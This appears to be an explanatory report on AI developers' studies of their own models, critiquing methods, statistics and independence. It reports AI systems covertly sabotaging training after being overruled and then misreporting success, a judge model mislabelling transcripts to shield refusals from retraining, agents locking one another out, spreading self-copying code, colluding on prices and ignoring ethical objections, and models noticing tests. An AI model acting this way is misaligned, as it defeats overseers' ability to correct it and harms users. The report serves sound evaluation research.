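# AI developers' own studies of how their models behave in groups and with people: methods, replication and independence

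## How AI developers study and report their models' behaviour

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They sell these models and publish much of what is known about how they behave. A growing part of that research concerns agents, which are models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a terminal, email or a web browser. The model itself only produces text, so software called a scaffold gives it instructions, tools and memory, carries out the commands it writes and returns the results. To study an agent, researchers usually give it a task and let it work until it stops. Each complete attempt, from first prompt to end state, is called a run. The record of a run is called a transcript, and it contains the messages, the tool calls and whatever written reasoning the researchers can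 see.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, July 2026) describes a test in which Google's model Gemini 3.1 Pro ran training experiments for a team in a fictional Google DeepMind research project. The team had decided to remove a new model's internal representations associated with introspection. Gemini could read old Slack messages showing that it had objected twice and that the project lead had then restricted its posting rights. Gemini secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. In one run, it planted a file of zeros where the training program would load it instead of the approved data. The training finished normally but removed none of the representations. Gemini reported success, and admitted the change only when the project lead asked whether the summary had left anything out. Eleven other models went through the same scenario 20 times each. Ten never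 sabotaged the work covertly, and Kimi K2.6 did so once.

How much weight this result deserves depends on four separate questions. The first is whether the measurement is reliable, meaning that another 20 runs would give a similar count and that the transcripts were sorted correctly. The second is whether the result holds outside the test, which researchers call external validity. The test used a fictional Slack workspace, and models often remark on how such a setting differs from a real company. Gemini wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation. Recognising that it is probably in a test, known as evaluation awareness, may change what a model does, though here covert sabotage was about as common with the remark (7 of 12 runs) as without it (4 of 8).

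Replication concerns whether others can obtain the result again, with the same materials or altered ones. Lynch and colleagues posted all 240 transcripts and ran the scenario with Petri, an open-source program in which one model plays the colleagues and surroundings of another, so an outsider could at least try. Independence concerns who was free to contradict the finding. Here it means freedom from the developer in money, access to the model, the choice of what to test and the right to publish. None of the five authors works at Google. Two work at Anthropic, a competitor of Google, and Lynch did the work on an Anthropic fellowship. A fourth author, Robert Kirk, works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body.

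### Where the findings appear

Developers publish their findings in several forms, which differ mainly in who checks the text before the public sees it.

Developers publish a system card with a model to report their tests and their view of the risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, runs past 200 pages. The developer's staff write the card and decide when it is finished. Outside testers may supply findings for parts of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, includes results from AISI and from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. But no journal or referee has to approve the card. Outsiders can review it once it is public. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a centre at the research institute Simula, assesses how far readers can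 verify that card, but does not evaluate the models.

A research post is a study that a developer publishes on its own website without journal review. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, where the Gemini study appeared, publishes "research notes and early findings" that the team does not think warrant full publication. Some posts still report large studies. For Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers ran a conflict between three agents with incompatible orders 120 times per model. Colleagues comment on drafts, and Lynch and colleagues thank 18 people for doing so, but none of the 18 had an editor's power to send the paper back. Small errors get through, such as a sentence in the Gemini study that gives Claude Opus 4.7 an intervention rate of 2 in 20 and then describes Grok 4.3's 3 in 20 as the lowest overall.

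A technical or incident report reconstructs something that went wrong in real use or during testing. OpenAI wrote one about the Hugging Face incident of 2026, which centred on difficult hacking exercises. Earlier OpenAI models misbehaved more severely in that incident than the company's models usually do. The company that ran the agents normally holds the logs, so readers depend on its account unless it gives outsiders access to them.

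A preprint is a scientific paper that its authors post before peer review, or without it. Some preprints are later submitted to a conference or journal, where outside researchers can reject them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, would sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants in a simulated AI lab. Kirk also worked on the Gemini study, and such overlaps matter when counting independent researchers in this field.

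### The steps of a study

A developer's choice of research question limits what the final number can mean. Lynch and colleagues wanted to know whether a hard search would find current models doing something seriously wrong. Estimating how often a model does wrong in ordinary work requires a sample of that work. The intended audience can also shape the question. In an earlier Anthropic exercise, models blackmailed a fictional user to avoid shutdown. A member of the company's alignment-science team told the writer Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was to have "something to describe to policymakers" (quoted in Willison, 2026). That aim is not improper, but it favours vivid failures over common ones.

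OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, in two ways. In one test, researchers picked the hardest hacking problems they could find and planted a forbidden shortcut beside them. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol made a substantial attempt to exploit the shortcut in 55.4% of cases. In the other, they replayed 54,218 coding tasks from the company's internal traffic, and a monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour in 0.135% of them. The figures do not conflict, because the tests count different acts, but either figure alone would give a misleading picture of the model.

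Developers then write the scenario and prompts, and may revise them repeatedly. Lynch and colleagues imagine a deployment in which a failure would do harm, write it up, run it, read the transcripts and revise. They developed the sabotage scenario especially against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they warn that a low rate for another model may only mean that they never found the version that would bring out the behaviour. OpenAI staff similarly "repeatedly revised" a test in which agents come across a message board full of improper instructions, in order to bring out the behaviour. Wording can greatly affect the results. AISI gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the stated scope did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when AISI edited the scope to rule out the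 internet more explicitly.

The scaffold and its permissions limit what a model can do wrong. Gemini could plant its file of zeros because it could write to a folder from which the training program loaded data without checking them. Without that permission, no model could have carried out this particular sabotage. Instructions in the scaffold matter as well. In OpenAI's simulated offices, GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended harm such as unauthorised purchases in 18.8% of tasks, and in 8.0% once the researchers showed it a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. Technical settings can matter as much. In another experiment, Lynch and colleagues first allowed Claude Opus 4.8 about 10,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) per answer and measured an error rate of 50.0%. With 32,000 tokens the rate was 74.4%, because the lower limit had cut the model off before it gave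 its wrong answers. Settings can also change unnoticed. Gray Swan, a company that tests models against hidden malicious instructions, found that its runs labelled "without thinking" for earlier Anthropic cards had in fact used thinking after a default changed.

Researchers also choose which models and versions to test. In a whistleblowing scenario, an older Grok 4 sent internal test data to government contacts in one run, but Grok 4.3 leaked nothing in 20 runs. A scenario tuned on one company's model and then applied to all models will tend to make other companies' models look better. Readers may suspect rivalry when Anthropic staff helped to write a study whose most striking result concerns a Google model, but Claude models misbehave most in two of its four case studies.

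The number of runs depends mostly on money and time. Lynch and colleagues used 20 runs per model, which they consider enough to show that a behaviour recurs but too few to rank models by how often it occurs.

Researchers then score the runs. People can carefully read a few hundred transcripts, but for larger sets researchers use an LLM judge, a language model that reads each transcript and assigns it to an outcome category. The definition of a category can determine the result. In a scenario where a founder hides a payment from investors, Lynch and colleagues counted only tampering with company records, so an agent that sent every investor a misleading notice but did nothing else scored zero.

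The judge can also be wrong. The same researchers gave judges 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an order and asked whether it had followed instructions. The correct label was "non-compliant". When told that transcripts with this label would help to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. The error rate fell to 16.7% when the model was told that the "compliant" label would be used for this purpose instead. A stricter definition of compliance reduced the original 85.6% to 6.7%, but 75.6% of the calls then returned no usable label, mostly because the model declined to give one. GPT-5.5, which scored the Gemini runs, erred in 11.1% of calls under the original prompt. That figure can't be applied to the sabotage scores, because the task was different and the researchers had picked the transcripts to tempt Claude,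 but the results show that the judge needs its own test.

Even a small error rate matters when a behaviour is rare. If a judge wrongly flags one in twenty runs without sabotage, a model that never sabotages anything has a 64% chance of being flagged at least once in 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 was flagged once, for making a backup copy without permission and not mentioning it, and a stricter or laxer judge might have classified this differently.

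Most readers will remember the quotations rather than the rates, so the choice of transcripts matters. Lynch and colleagues open each case with the clearest example they found, and they chose their main cases from runs in which the model did not mention a test, which excluded 12 of Gemini's 20 runs. The reasoning they quote is a summary that the public interface returns, not the model's raw chain of thought, so when Gemini resolves to "intervene subtly", the wording may be the summariser's.

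Anthropic carried out an unusual internal review for its September card. Staff gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, access to many of the company's internal Slack channels and asked it whether the draft chapter on alignment misrepresented what they knew. In its published review, the model judged the draft accurate but had reservations about what had been selected for inclusion. The card described one incident at an outside partner but covered two related observations only in aggregate. Anthropic replied that it needed third-party approval to describe those two and thought them less concerning. The exercise was more candid than silence would have been, but the reviewer was Anthropic's own product and Anthropic decided what to publish.

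Developers may revise a card after publishing it. OpenAI's card came out on 3 September 2026, and its change log has six entries from that month. In one, OpenAI corrected health scores after finding a misconfigured test. In another, it removed a chart comparing two metrics, and in a third it added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Anyone who cites such a card should note the date they read it.

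### Sampling error and the Wilson interval

Even with a perfect judge and a fixed scenario, chance would affect the count, and another twenty runs could give a different one. The standard interval is the observed rate p plus or minus 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of runs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) urged researchers to report intervals and relied on this approach. The formula is unreliable for small samples. At 0 of 20, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the true rate is certain to be zero. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of evaluations and found that at 100 data points the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) had also recommended for small samples in *Interval Estimation for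 a Binomial Proportion*.

The Wilson interval collects every true rate that would make the observed result unsurprising. A candidate rate stays in if the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of it, with the standard error calculated from the candidate and not from the observation. Solving that condition gives the two limits:

( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Over many repeated experiments, about 95% of the intervals made this way contain the true rate.

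Gemini's runs were covert in 11 cases out of 20, so p is 0.55, z²/2n is 0.096 and z²/n is 0.192. The square root is 0.1216, which multiplied by 1.96 gives 0.238. The 95% confidence limits are (0.646 − 0.238)/1.192 and (0.646 + 0.238)/1.192, or about 34% and 74%. The data are consistent with any rate from about a third to three quarters, so "more than half the time" is too strong a claim.

For a model with 0 of 20, p is zero and both terms in the numerator equal 0.096. The lower limit is 0 and the upper is 0.192/1.192, about 16%. A direct calculation supports this limit, since a model that sabotaged 16% of the time would show no sabotage in 20 runs about 3% of the time. Researchers would need 381 runs with no sabotage to bring the upper limit under 1%. Kimi's 1 of 20 gives a range of roughly 1% to 24%, which covers almost all of the range for zero. Gemini's range does not overlap with the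 range for zero, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap between Gemini and the ten models that showed no sabotage.

The interval does not account for the choice of scenario or for scoring errors. Twenty runs of one scenario are a sample of what Gemini does in that scenario, not of what it does across the range of situations in which people might use it. Lynch and colleagues say that their error bars leave out mistakes by the judge. Researchers can estimate these mistakes separately by having people label a set of transcripts and counting how many of the human-identified cases the judge also finds. That count has its own sampling error. In an example from *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), a model finds 264 of 300 such cases, and the Wilson interval for its detection rate runs from 83.8% to 91.2%.

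The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. The mislabelling experiment used 90 calls on 18 transcripts, or five per transcript, and five readings of the same transcript will tend to agree. Intervals that treat all 90 calls as independent are therefore too narrow.

A very large sample does not make a doubtful test reliable. Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. This gives a Wilson interval of about 0.11% to 0.27%, which is extremely precise for this field. But Apollo said in OpenAI's card that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model either way. Apollo had three days for the work, and 50.6% of Astra's samples at the highest reasoning setting expressed awareness of being in an evaluation.

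### Why developers study their own models

Developers have good reasons to do this work themselves. They have the model months before anyone else, including snapshots from the middle of training and versions without safeguards, and they can still change it if a test goes badly. They can also read its raw reasoning. Apollo, an outside evaluator, could see Astra's raw reasoning for two of its three days but could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it had to compare Astra's evaluation awareness with that of the older GPT-5.5. Developers also have the computing power to replay 54,218 tasks on two models, and the private traffic from which to draw the tasks. Most of these advantages disappear when a lab studies a rival's model through the public interface, because it then has the same access as any other outsider.

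A developer studying its own models has an interest in the results and control over what is published. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Audit Cards* that companies have strong incentives to game evaluations of their products and to influence the reporting. They want every evaluation report to state who did the testing, what access and resources the testers had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the result. Most of these details were missing from the majority of the 20 reports they examined. The obvious bias is towards reassuring results, but a developer can also be biased towards alarming ones, which may help its case with policymakers or embarrass a competitor.

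AI developers publish some findings that do not help sales. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. Selective reporting is a likelier problem than wholesale suppression, and harder to rule out, because readers cannot see any scenarios that staff dropped or observations that a partner would not clear for release. Developers also decide who else can examine their models. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, an article on the trade site eWeek, reported in September 2026 that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 before launch, although it had been able to test Mythos 5. That same month, Anthropic acknowledged in its card that outside evaluators, not its internal evaluations, had caught the recent incidents in which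 its models went beyond their permitted bounds during cybersecurity tests.

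## Experiments that put several agents in one environment

Lynch and colleagues tested one model at a time and used a program to play everyone it interacted with. Many companies now run several agents side by side, in what researchers call a multi-agent setting. Agents in these settings can help or obstruct one another, and an agent that behaves well alone may not behave well with others. In August 2026 Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities and behaviour in AI models, published *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, a series of experiments on such settings that used only Claude models.

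### Three agents, one backend

In the best-known experiment, Anthropic started three copies of the same model, each on its own virtual machine, and gave them access to a fourth machine with a backend (the server-side part of an application) written in Python. One copy was told to rewrite the backend in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. The copies started with no information about one another. Because all three were working on the same live service, at most one could succeed. The researchers observed each run for four hours and completed 120 runs per model. They based the experiment on behaviour they had seen in real-world use, but give no details of that case.

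All the models soon took the others' changes for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage one another while guarding their own work. Agents cut one another off from the server, shut down one another's programs and disguised what they were doing. Some deployed malicious code that could copy itself. One agent running Claude Mythos Preview considered shutting the other two out, which it called "potentially harmful to real colleagues". It weighed that harm against an endless contest that would leave the service unusable.

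Anthropic sorted the runs by how the conflict ended. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to go on, and in a truce if all three agreed to a resolution, such as standing down. The remaining runs were still unsettled when time ran out. About 98% of the runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. If 98% means 118 of 120 runs, the Wilson interval runs from 94% to 99.5%, so chance does not plausibly explain the difference from the older models.

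The definition of a truce matters much more than sampling error here. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then undid the lockout, and the three came to terms. Anthropic counted these runs as truces. The same label therefore covers quite different events:

| Course of the run | Anthropic's category | Did an agent lock others out? | Who chose the language? |
|---|---|---|---|
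| One agent shuts the others out and keeps control | Force | Yes | That agent |
| All but one agent refuse to go on | Passivity | Possibly | The remaining agent |
| The agents stand down and ask for a human | Truce | No | A person |
| The agents hold a performance contest and the losers concede | Truce | No | The agents |
| One agent shuts the others out, restores their access and agrees terms | Truce | Yes | A person or the agents |

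The 98% figure is the right one for judging whether the agents eventually cooperate. Anthropic does not report how many runs included a lockout at any point, which would matter more to someone deciding whether to give agents administrator rights. It does write that Mythos-class models often lock out other agents before resolving the conflict productively.

In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to test the three versions against one another and keep the fastest. The Rust agent's reasoning shows it looking for a measure that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust, and reminding itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost and gave up the tasks their users had set them. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, an essay for people who build multi-agent systems, calls this a failure of delegation because the agents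 made a deal among themselves that discarded two users' requirements.

That criticism needs qualifying, because the researchers had made the three orders incompatible, so two users would be disappointed whatever the agents did. The agents could still leave the choice to a person, and in many truces they asked for human help. The published results do not separate these truces from those the agents settled themselves, although the difference matters more to a user than whether the agents stopped fighting.

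The time limit also affects the comparison. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours, but dozens of runs with the two older models had not settled after four. With more time, some of those might have ended in a truce or by force.

Finally, the agents may have suspected a test, since it would be odd for a real company to give three workers contradictory orders and the power to lock one another out. Anthropic's June 2026 system card describes Mythos 5's rates of evaluation awareness as significant and "not always verbalized", so searching the transcripts for remarks about a test would not find every case. The August post contains no count of such remarks and does not identify who or what assigned the runs to categories. The June card also reports that Mythos 5 takes reckless or destructive actions for its users' goals somewhat more often than Opus 4.8 does, which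 is consistent with the lockouts that came before some of the truces.

### Pooling facts and spotting lies

Another experiment used the hidden profile, a design from social psychology in which a group has to choose between two options. The facts that all members know favour the worse option, but other facts, each known to a single member, show that the other option is better. The group can find the right answer only if members volunteer what they alone know and the rest take it seriously. Anthropic ran 400 groups of four agents for each model. The groups discussed decisions about hiring, investment or buying property, and then voted.

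In groups of Mythos 5 agents, a majority chose the better option in about 85% of cases, compared with 17% to 36% in groups of the other models. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time, so the problem was the exchange of information, not the difficulty of the decision. Four agents voting at random would produce a majority for the better option in 5 of 16 cases, or 31%, because a two-two split is not a majority. Some of the weaker groups therefore did about as well as chance, and others did worse.

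Anthropic concludes that performance rises with the intelligence of the model. However, one model reached 85% and all the others clustered far below it, which looks more like a single jump than a steady rise. The final vote also does not show whether an agent never mentioned its decisive fact or mentioned it and failed to persuade anyone. A developer would need different remedies for these two failures.

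A companion experiment tested whether a model notices that a source is lying. A listening agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using only reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the researchers never warned the listener that any source might be unreliable. Because the reports overlapped, a lie would sooner or later contradict an honest report. Anthropic compared the listener with two simple rules, one that accepts every report and one that ignores the liar as soon as two other scouts contradict it. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy on routes stayed near 85%, while that of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Because the scouts were scripts, the experiment tested one model's judgement, and it is not evidence that Mythos 5 agents keep one another honest.

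A model trained to be more suspicious would do better with the lying scout but might do worse in the hidden-profile groups, where the others need to believe the member whose information differs from theirs. Anthropic makes this point itself, and argues that people manage this tension between suspicion and trust with institutions such as courts and reputations, for which agents have no equivalent yet.

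### Prices and queues

In the pricing experiment, three to eight agents sold the same product in a Bertrand game, a model of markets in which sellers compete only on price. Buyers go to the cheapest seller, so each seller gains by slightly undercutting the others, and in the simplest version the price falls to cost. The agents all paid the same wholesale price, and each had instructions to maximise its own profit. When the researchers gave the agents a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had agreed on minimum prices.

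The evidence of collusion through the private channel is strong because the agents wrote their agreement down. Anthropic also reports that the agents still colluded after the researchers removed all direct communication, matching prices to the penny through a public board of listings. Matching prices do not establish collusion on their own, because sellers with identical costs also end up at identical prices when competition works, only at a lower level. The two cases differ in how far the price stays above the wholesale price, and the post gives neither that margin nor the number of games.

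In the job-queue experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system of limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, about one in 20,500. At that rate, one program sends 108,000 requests an hour, so 22 programs would reach 2.4 million in about an hour. No agent needed to do anything extraordinary to produce that total, and each could have had a sensible reason to ask often. Anthropic picked this run for its post and does not report how the other runs went.

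### Searching for vulnerabilities and building a game

Anthropic also tested whether cooperation makes agents better at their work. It instructed 45 agents to find security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Each had its own machine, and they shared a forum where they could divide the work and review one another's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. For comparison, the researchers assigned parts of the code to agents that had no contact with one another.

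With Mythos Preview, the cooperating agents found 266 vulnerabilities and the independent agents found 21. But the cooperating agents also used more tokens, 27 million compared with 6.5 million. They used about 102,000 tokens per finding, while the independent agents used about 310,000. Adjusting for token use reduces the cooperating agents' advantage from nearly thirteen-fold to three-fold.

The groups also differed in where they searched. Anthropic confined the independent agents to core directories, while about half of the cooperating agents' 266 findings came from outside them. Dividing all 27 million tokens by the remaining 133 or so findings gives about 203,000 tokens per finding. This overstates the cooperating agents' token use per finding, because they spent some of those tokens outside the core directories, but it is still about a third lower than the independent agents' figure.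 However, the independent agents made only 21 findings, so luck could account for much of that gap, and Anthropic calls the two methods comparable within the core directories.

Anthropic also calls the methods largely complementary, because they had only 12 findings in common. Those 12 are a small share of the cooperating agents' 266 findings but more than half of the independent agents' 21. The cooperating agents also found many vulnerabilities that the independent agents had not been instructed to look for. With Opus 4.8, the cooperating agents found only 41 vulnerabilities, so the choice of model mattered at least as much as the forum.

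Agents that write one program together depend on one another, while agents that search for bugs barely do. To study the first case, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. It tried five models and three sets of instructions, one of which appointed a chief executive and told the other agents to take assignments from it. All the games were bad, and the instructions made little difference. *The Agents Called a Truce* gives a likely reason the chief executive failed: it had a title in its prompt but no power to cancel work or control a budget.

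The models did differ in how they worked. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which somebody then merges into the main version. In groups of 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests and closed few of them, often because the changes conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly by keeping out of one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 merged a high proportion while also doing a good deal of work on shared files. A university team that used more than 650 two-agent tasks likewise identified a lack of social intelligence, rather than of coding skill, as the main obstacle (Stanford HAI, *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*).

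The finding about Sonnet 5 rests on a measure of code sharing that Anthropic defines only in words. For one agent and one file, the score is the proportion of the file that other agents wrote. The agent's overall score is the average of its file scores, weighted by "the proportion of code on each file" that came from the agent. This weighting can be read in two ways, and a formula or a few lines of code would have shown which one Anthropic meant. If an agent writes all of a 100-line file and 500 lines of a 5,000-line file, its sharing scores are 0 and 0.9. If the weights are its shares of the two files, 1 and 0.1, the average is 0.09/1.1, or 0.08. If the weights are the lines it wrote, 100 and 500, the average is 450/600, or 0.75.

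### How much thirty similar agents can show

Copies of one model tend to do the same thing when they have the same instructions and surrounding software. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When asked to make something impressive, more than half of a group built either a compiler or a ray tracer (a program that renders images by following rays of light). Engineers at Anthropic saw the same tendency when parallel agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes.

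This similarity limits what a large group can prove. Suppose that m agents take part in one run, that a measurement on each has variance s², and that the correlation between any two of them is r. The variance of their average is then

(s²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)r)

With independent agents, r is zero and the variance is s²/m. The second factor is the penalty for similarity. Dividing the total number of agents n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative:

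n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

For a single run of 30 agents, n and m are both 30, and the result falls quickly as r rises:

| Correlation r | Effective sample size of 30 agents |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 12.2 |
| 0.1 | 7.7 |
| 0.35 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 1 |

The branch names allow a rough estimate of r. Thirty agents form 435 pairs, and the 18 that chose the same name form 153 of them, so at least 35% of pairs agreed. Unrelated programmers would almost never choose the same name, so the agreement rate can serve as an estimate of r. At that rate, the 30 agents provide about as much information as 2.7 independent observations. Eighty agents would provide as much as 2.8, so enlarging the group adds almost nothing, while a second group working from different instructions would roughly double the information. However, one run is a poor basis for estimating r, and r will differ from one decision to another.

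The right value also depends on the question. If a researcher only wants to know how often this model, with this prompt, picks "mvp-game-loop", the agents' common origin doesn't matter, because it is part of what the researcher is studying. The 30 choices are then close to independent as long as no agent copied another, and the Wilson interval around 18 of 30 is 42% to 75%. The penalty applies when the researcher generalises to other prompts or to AI agents at large. It also applies within a run when agents can see and react to one another, as they do in nearly all of these experiments.

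Anthropic correctly counts runs rather than agents in the backend experiment. The 120 runs had three agents each, or 360 in total, but a truce by definition involves all three, so r is 1 and the effective sample is 360/(1 + 2), or 120. The hidden-profile results are less clear, because the 400 groups per model may have faced far fewer distinct decisions. If there were 20 decisions with 20 groups each, and r was 0.2 within a decision, the 400 groups would be worth about 83 independent ones. The interval around Mythos 5's 85% would widen from 81–88% to 76–91%, still far above the next best model's 36%.

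Similar agents are also more likely to fail together. If 30 agents each make a certain mistake 10% of the time, independently, the chance that they all make it together is negligible, but if they always choose alike, it is 10%. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation argues that developers underestimate this risk, and that a model monitoring other models should ideally come from a different family. Anderson wrote this soon after the Hugging Face attack, in which some agents cited their peers' conduct as a reason to carry on.

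Acting alike can help, however. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), simulated agents had to resolve conflicts, mostly over goals, without discussing them. Agents using some models, including Phi-4, Ministral 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, reached the same decision more than 90% of the time, but agreement varied greatly across the seven models. With every model, agents finished 0.28 to 2.76 steps sooner on average when they decided for themselves than when they followed a fixed rule. In Anthropic's own experiments, pricing agents all arrived at the same idea and made money at the buyers' expense, but agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma all betrayed one another at the same moment and lost most of their rewards.

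### Organisations of agents

The agents in the backend experiment had incompatible orders. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead studies agents that have different roles but one common goal. It examines whether a group of models, each trained to follow its developer's rules of conduct, follows those rules as well as one such model does alone. Five of the eight authors, including all three lead authors, work at Anthropic, two belong to the MATS Program, and one belongs to the Constellation Institute.

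The researchers built 12 tasks in which profit and good conduct conflict. Ten took the form of requests to a consulting firm, based on large enforcement actions by ten US federal agencies. In one, a regional bank wants higher profits from its loans, a goal that Countrywide Financial once pursued through discriminatory lending. Copies of one model played the firm's managers, specialists and interns, who emailed one another and produced a proposal. The baseline was a single copy of the same model. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave it the list of roles and told it to simulate the firm's deliberations before writing.

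The other two tasks were programming jobs. A project manager and several coders, or a single coder allowed more steps, built one system to recommend news articles and another to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The researchers ran each consulting task 15 times and each programming task 50 times. They scored the programs by running them on fresh data. An LLM judge scored the consulting proposals using two rubrics, one from a consulting competition and one adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude.

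With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents on average. The difference was extreme in the loan task, where Shen and colleagues report scores, on scales from 0 to 1, of 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics for the single agent, against 0.8 and 0.35 for the organisation. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers and proposed a financial health programme instead, while the organisation planned to identify customers in poor districts and sell them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing offers.

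In the programming tasks, the researchers gave false news articles more views on average, so the task design means that a system recommending more of them scores better on business and worse on ethics. "More effective" and "less aligned" therefore describe the same result in these tasks, which is that organisations chose a different point on a fixed trade-off. In the consulting tasks, a proposal can more easily be both profitable and ethical.

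Shen and colleagues checked two alternative explanations for the single agents' higher ethics scores. The first was that single agents refused more often, and a refusal earns a perfect ethics score. Excluding all refusals reduced their advantage from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a scale from 1 to 7. The second was that the judge rewarded cautious language. To test this, the researchers had people rate 74 proposals without knowing their source, and told them to consider what each plan would do if carried out. The human ratings averaged 0.72 for single agents and 0.38 for organisations, a somewhat smaller gap than between the judge's averages of 0.85 and 0.42. Human and machine scores correlated moderately, at 0.57, and the raters were crowdworkers, not specialists in ethics or law.

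The transcripts suggest how the gap arises. Managers split up the work, and an agent given a narrow part, such as a financial projection, considered only that part. Agents with broader roles raised ethical objections by email, but others ignored them and later dropped them from the conversation. In one run of the news task, a coder asked a colleague to approve a ranking that maximised misinformation, and the colleague approved it despite having written a more balanced one. An independent simulation in Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* had a similar result. A group of agents gradually formed a false picture of its own institution, while a single agent given the same scenario did not.

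An abstract for the ICLR 2026 conference, *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, reported the effect "across all settings". The later paper has the weaker "can be" in its title, and its results justify the change. With Opus 4.5, the ethical penalty for working as an organisation shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consulting tasks and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.142 in the news task. Sonnet 4 showed a large gap. Two OpenAI models did not show it overall, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even alone and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format. The researchers also graded the OpenAI models against a rubric drawn from OpenAI's published rules and found differences in only some scenarios.

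The effect therefore depends on the model and task, and had largely disappeared from two of the three settings by Opus 4.5, which is itself well behind the current models. The study is nonetheless easier to check than the August experiments because it has a single-agent baseline, human ratings and a discussion of its limits, and Shen and colleagues have posted the prompts, code and graders. Readers can also catch slips by comparing versions. Countrywide's settlement is $355 million in the paper and $335 million in the authors' blog summary.

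### Objections to the August experiments

Most of the security executives who commented in TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* accepted Anthropic's findings without question and recommended remedies, mainly tighter permissions and better records of what agents do. Several of them sell security products or services. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs wrongly said that the agents did not report their malicious actions afterwards. In many of the runs that ended in a truce, the agents apologised in writing and asked a person to step in.

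*The Agents Called a Truce* is more careful about method. The researchers planted the contradictory orders and supplied the administrator rights, which rarely occur together in normal use. The experiment can therefore show how a conflict develops but not how often one will arise, and Anthropic does not claim otherwise. Planting the conflict would be a more serious flaw in a study that presented its rates as forecasts.

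The essay also objects that every model came from one family. Anthropic concedes this, and expects real agents to vary more because they will have different histories and will not all be Claudes. This limitation particularly affects the 98% figure, because three copies of Mythos 5 are likely to think of the same compromise and find it fair for the same reasons. The experiment provides no evidence on whether Mythos 5 would reach a truce with a Gemini or GPT agent.

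The most serious objection to the August study is that Anthropic published it as a research post without a paper, code or transcripts, and appears not to have released any since. Outsiders can build their own version of the backend conflict from the description, but they cannot re-score Anthropic's runs or count the lockouts that preceded a truce. The company's researchers can release such materials, since Lynch and colleagues shared their transcripts and Shen and colleagues shared their code.

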